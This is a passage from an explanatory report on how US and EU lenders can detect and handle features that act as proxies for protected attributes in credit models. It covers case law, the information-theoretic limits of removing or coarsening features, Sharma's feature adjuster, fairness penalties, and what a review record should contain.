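European law is stricter about keeping a proxy. A company generally cannot justify direct discrimination, and Weerts and colleagues argue that using a feature inextricably linked to a protected attribute can count as direct discrimination. Accuracy is not a defence, and in *Test-Achats* the EU's Court of Justice rejected the use of sex in setting insurance premiums even though sex helps predict claims.

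The EU court reads "inextricably linked" more broadly than UK judges, who require an exact correspondence, as in *James v Eastleigh*. In *WABE*, the EU court held that an employer's ban on all visible signs of political, philosophical or religious belief was not direct discrimination on the ground of religion or belief, since everyone may have one. But a ban limited to conspicuous, large signs could be, because some religions require a head covering. That ban would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge, so it would not be direct discrimination under the UK test.

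*Jyske Finans*, the case about country of birth, limits which proxies can count as direct discrimination. Weerts and colleagues read the decisions together as requiring a deterministic link for direct discrimination but only a statistical one for indirect discrimination. On that reading, the occupation "private household service" is probably not inextricably linked to sex, because being a woman does not put anyone in that job, even though 94% of the people in it in the Adult data are women. A lender could therefore try to justify using the occupation column as a proportionate means to a legitimate end, but could not do the same for the relationship column, whose values include "husband" and "wife".

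### Removing the feature

Deleting a column is the most common response to a flag, and it often achieves less than the column's score suggests. By the chain rule, the information that the inputs lose is

I(all features; S) − I(the other features; S) = I(X; S | the other features)

Deleting a flagged feature X removes only the information about the protected attribute that X adds to the remaining columns. In the invented city, where each postal code has its own bank branch, deleting either the postal code or the branch column removes none of that information if the other column stays.

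Information spread over many weak columns is even harder to remove. The hundred yes/no columns from the earlier example together predict a person's sex correctly about 84% of the time. Deleting any one of them leaves the accuracy at about 84%, and deleting fifty lowers it only to about 76%.

Black and colleagues found that most of the firms their interviewees described rely on "drop-one" analysis, in which they remove one feature at a time, retrain the model and compare the results. A former regulator said that this "tends to be as far as companies go". An engineer called it an old-school method that no longer works, and the arithmetic supports this for models with many overlapping inputs. If the lender tested the postal code and the branch in turn, removing either one on its own would change neither accuracy nor the approval gap, and the lender might conclude that location doesn't matter.

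A reviewer can avoid this mistake by grouping columns by what they describe and removing one whole group at a time, such as all the location columns, then all the employment columns. Comparing a classifier's log loss in predicting S before and after each removal shows whether the remaining columns can replace the group.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

A few firms train thousands of candidate models with different features and settings, and choose the fairest among those whose performance is within 1–2% of the best. One engineer's firm used applicants' group data only to score the finished models, never as an input, and its lawyers accepted this. The search can find combinations of changes, such as dropping both the postal code and the branch, that testing single deletions would miss.

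What happens to a flagged feature depends largely on how much performance a firm is willing to lose, and this varied widely between firms. Some allowed no loss. A change of 0.000001 in AUC is not meaningful, though one interviewee described modellers who argued that it was. With 10,000 test applicants, of whom 1,000 defaulted, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.009. The difference between two similar models tested on the same people is less uncertain, but its standard error is still far larger than 0.000001.

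Another interviewee pointed out that some lenders let a model's performance fall by 2.5% or 5% as conditions change before they retrain it, but won't accept a much smaller loss to make the model fairer. A lender would have trouble explaining that difference, so the routine decline it already tolerates is a sensible starting point for deciding how much performance to give up for fairness.

The way lenders divide the work also limits the search. At many firms, modellers have no access to race data and may not see the results of the discrimination tests either. An engineer said that modellers whose model failed "would just be told to change the model" without learning how. One bank gave its modellers an automatic tool that reports approximate bias without showing anyone's race. It capped the number of runs because someone who tried 150 versions could infer the demographic data from the results.

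### Coarsening the feature

Coarsening keeps part of a column by merging its values. It works best when the most revealing values are also the least useful for prediction. Sharma gives the example of a long credit history, which is useful to a lender but can be a proxy for age. A lender could cap the value. Suppose a table has 10,000 applicants, of whom 600 are 62 or older:

| Length of credit history | Applicants | Aged 62 or older |
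|---|---|---|
| 40 years or more | 400 | 300 |
| 20 to 39 years | 3,600 | 240 |
| Under 20 years | 6,000 | 60 |

The top row has a Bayes factor of 47, above the cut-off of 19. If the lender records everything over 20 years as "20 or more", the highest Bayes factor falls to 2.4 and the share of entropy falls from 36% to 15%, still above the 5% cut-off for review. This cap removes the value that singles out older people, but the column still carries information about age, so the lender needs a reason to keep it.

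Coarsening can also fail when the merged category is itself protected. Merging "Husband" and "Wife" into "Spouse" hides most of what the relationship column reveals about sex. But the Equal Credit Opportunity Act also forbids discrimination by marital status, so a US lender should remove the column.

### Transforming the feature

Sharma's "feature adjuster" changes each person's value by an amount calculated from that person's other features:

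adjusted value = original value + g(other features)

The function g can be a neural network or a set of decision trees. Training looks for a g that makes the adjusted column pass Sharma's detection test while changing the values as little as possible. It minimises M² + λ × (average squared change), where M approximates the highest rate of group membership in any region of the column and λ sets how heavily changes are penalised. M is an approximation because the real test sorts people into bins and takes a maximum, and neither step gives the training algorithm a smooth gradient. Sharma instead counts each person partly towards several neighbouring bins and uses a smooth version of the maximum. Training g requires the protected attribute, but applying g afterwards does not.

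Sharma tried it on the education column in the California census survey data, which has 24 levels and which the test had flagged for "some other race". The model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Its AUC was 0.896 with education and 0.887 without it. The results for a neural-network adjuster, compared with simply adding random noise to the column, were:

| Version of the education column | Highest group share in any region | AUC gain over removal | Share of the gain kept |
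|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 29% | 0.0102 | 100% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24% | 0.0091 | 89% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16% | 0.0079 | 77% |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14% | 0.0052 | 51% |
| Random noise, moderate | 26% | 0.0011 | 11% |
| Removed | 11% | 0 | 0% |

The adjuster clearly beats noise when the adjusted column is measured alone, but the lending model also receives the other features. Since g depends only on those features, anyone who knows g can subtract the correction and recover the original value. The adjusted column and the other features together therefore carry exactly as much information about race as before, and every limit on the approval gap from the previous section is unchanged. A flexible model may partly undo the correction during training, which probably helps explain why so much of the accuracy survives.

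The adjuster is therefore a remedy only for simple proxies. It might help a lender respond to a claim that a particular column stands in for race, but it does not show that the model has stopped using information about race, so the lender still has to check the model's decisions. Sharma also says that the legality of using group data this way, even offline, is unsettled.

Another transformation, the repair that Feldman and colleagues tested, aligns the groups' values by rank. To apply it, a lender must know each applicant's group at the moment of decision, which is a greater legal risk.

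### Penalising information in the decisions

The remaining technical option leaves the inputs alone and changes what the model learns from them. During training the model minimises

prediction error + λ × I(D;S)

where D is its decision or score. A larger λ makes the decisions reveal less about the group, usually at some cost in accuracy.

If the lender in the earlier example approves only high earners, it approves 30% of Black and 70% of white applicants, the mutual information between its decisions and race is 0.082 nats, and 10% of its borrowers default. To raise the adverse impact ratio to 0.8 without better information, it could approve about 57% of the remaining applicants at random. That would reduce the mutual information to 0.023 nats but raise the default rate to about 17%.

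If income is the accepted factor E, a penalty on I(D;S|E) would not change the original policy, because the decision reveals nothing more about race once income is known. The choice of E therefore matters more than the strength of the penalty. The advertising simulation by Dutta and colleagues supports this, since its unconditional penalty pushed the model towards an almost irrelevant feature. A small group barely affects either the conditional or the unconditional penalty unless the developer weights the groups equally.

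Developers often train a second model, an adversary, to guess S from the first model's score. The adversary's log loss gives a lower bound on I(D;S), and the first model is trained to raise that loss, which lowers the bound. One engineer interviewed for the 2026 study by Black and colleagues reported using adversarial networks to reduce bias and found them "way more impactful than the old drop-one analysis", but the account includes no figures. Developers who try this should test the result with a new classifier of a different type, because the first model may have learned only to defeat that adversary.

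The main obstacle is legal, because many lenders believe that using protected data anywhere in model development risks disparate treatment. Black and colleagues disagree, but the lenders' belief has kept most of these methods out of use. The CFPB's new position is likely to reinforce this caution. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the Bureau's objection that liability leads creditors into "balancing of race". In the New Haven firefighters' case in 2009, the Supreme Court ruled that the city had committed disparate treatment by refusing to promote white firefighters in order to avoid a disparate-impact claim. That was an employment case about people who had already taken the exam, and a lender that changes a model before using it is in a different position, but its lawyers will want to consider the ruling.

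### Matching the remedy to the finding

No option suits every flag. For a US lender, the earlier findings point to these choices:

| What the review found | Example | Reasonable choice |
|---|---|---|
| Some values all but define the attribute | "Husband" and "Wife" | Remove the column |
| The feature predicts the outcome only through the attribute | Loyalty card | Remove it and record the real cause, here income |
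| A legitimate factor explains the link | Savings account | Keep it and document the evidence |
| A few extreme values are revealing | Very long credit history | Merge those values, then test again |
| Several columns carry the same information | Postal code and nearest branch | Decide on them as a group |
| The model makes no use of the feature | A column whose removal leaves the scores unchanged | Remove it, since nothing is lost |

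Keeping the savings account feature is the right choice, but industry custom alone is not enough evidence for keeping a feature. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that their firm often skipped testing when a model used only ordinary credit data, partly because they were not sure what they would change. By that reasoning, the firm would also have skipped testing a model that used those data in a needlessly unequal way.

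### What the review record should contain

US lenders already write a memo for regulators when they want to use a model with a disparate impact. According to one of the interviewees, it describes the model, lists its variables, gives its performance and test results, and explains what happened to any less discriminatory alternatives. Some interviewees admitted that such documents mainly defend a decision already made. A record that also lets someone else check the feature review would contain:

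- **Data:** the population and dates, whether S was recorded or estimated, and the known error rates of any estimate.
- **Capacity:** for each group, the corrected mutual information in nats, the share of entropy, the most revealing values and the cut-offs, with the date on which someone set them.
- **Combinations:** the columns tested together, the types of classifier and the resulting lower bound.
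- **Use:** how the reviewer changed the feature, which related columns changed with it, and how many decisions changed.
- **Accepted factors:** each factor treated as legitimate, who accepted it, and why.
- **Outcomes:** approval rates for each group before and after any change, with the sample sizes.
- **Alternatives:** every model tried, its accuracy and its approval gap, and the performance loss that the lender had agreed in advance to tolerate.
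- **Decision:** who made it, which laws applied on that date, and what would trigger another review, such as a new column, a new market or a court ruling.

The record of rejected alternatives needs the most care. At many firms the business side can overrule the fair-lending team, and a memo that reports only the chosen model doesn't show how close the others came. The record could also become evidence, because the CFPB's test for a proxy now depends on intention. A note that the lender kept a feature because it predicts repayment within every group would support its defence, but a note that it kept a feature known to work only through race would support the other side. The 2026 amendments left Regulation B's record-retention rules unchanged, so before the review begins, a lender should establish which of these documents it has to keep.
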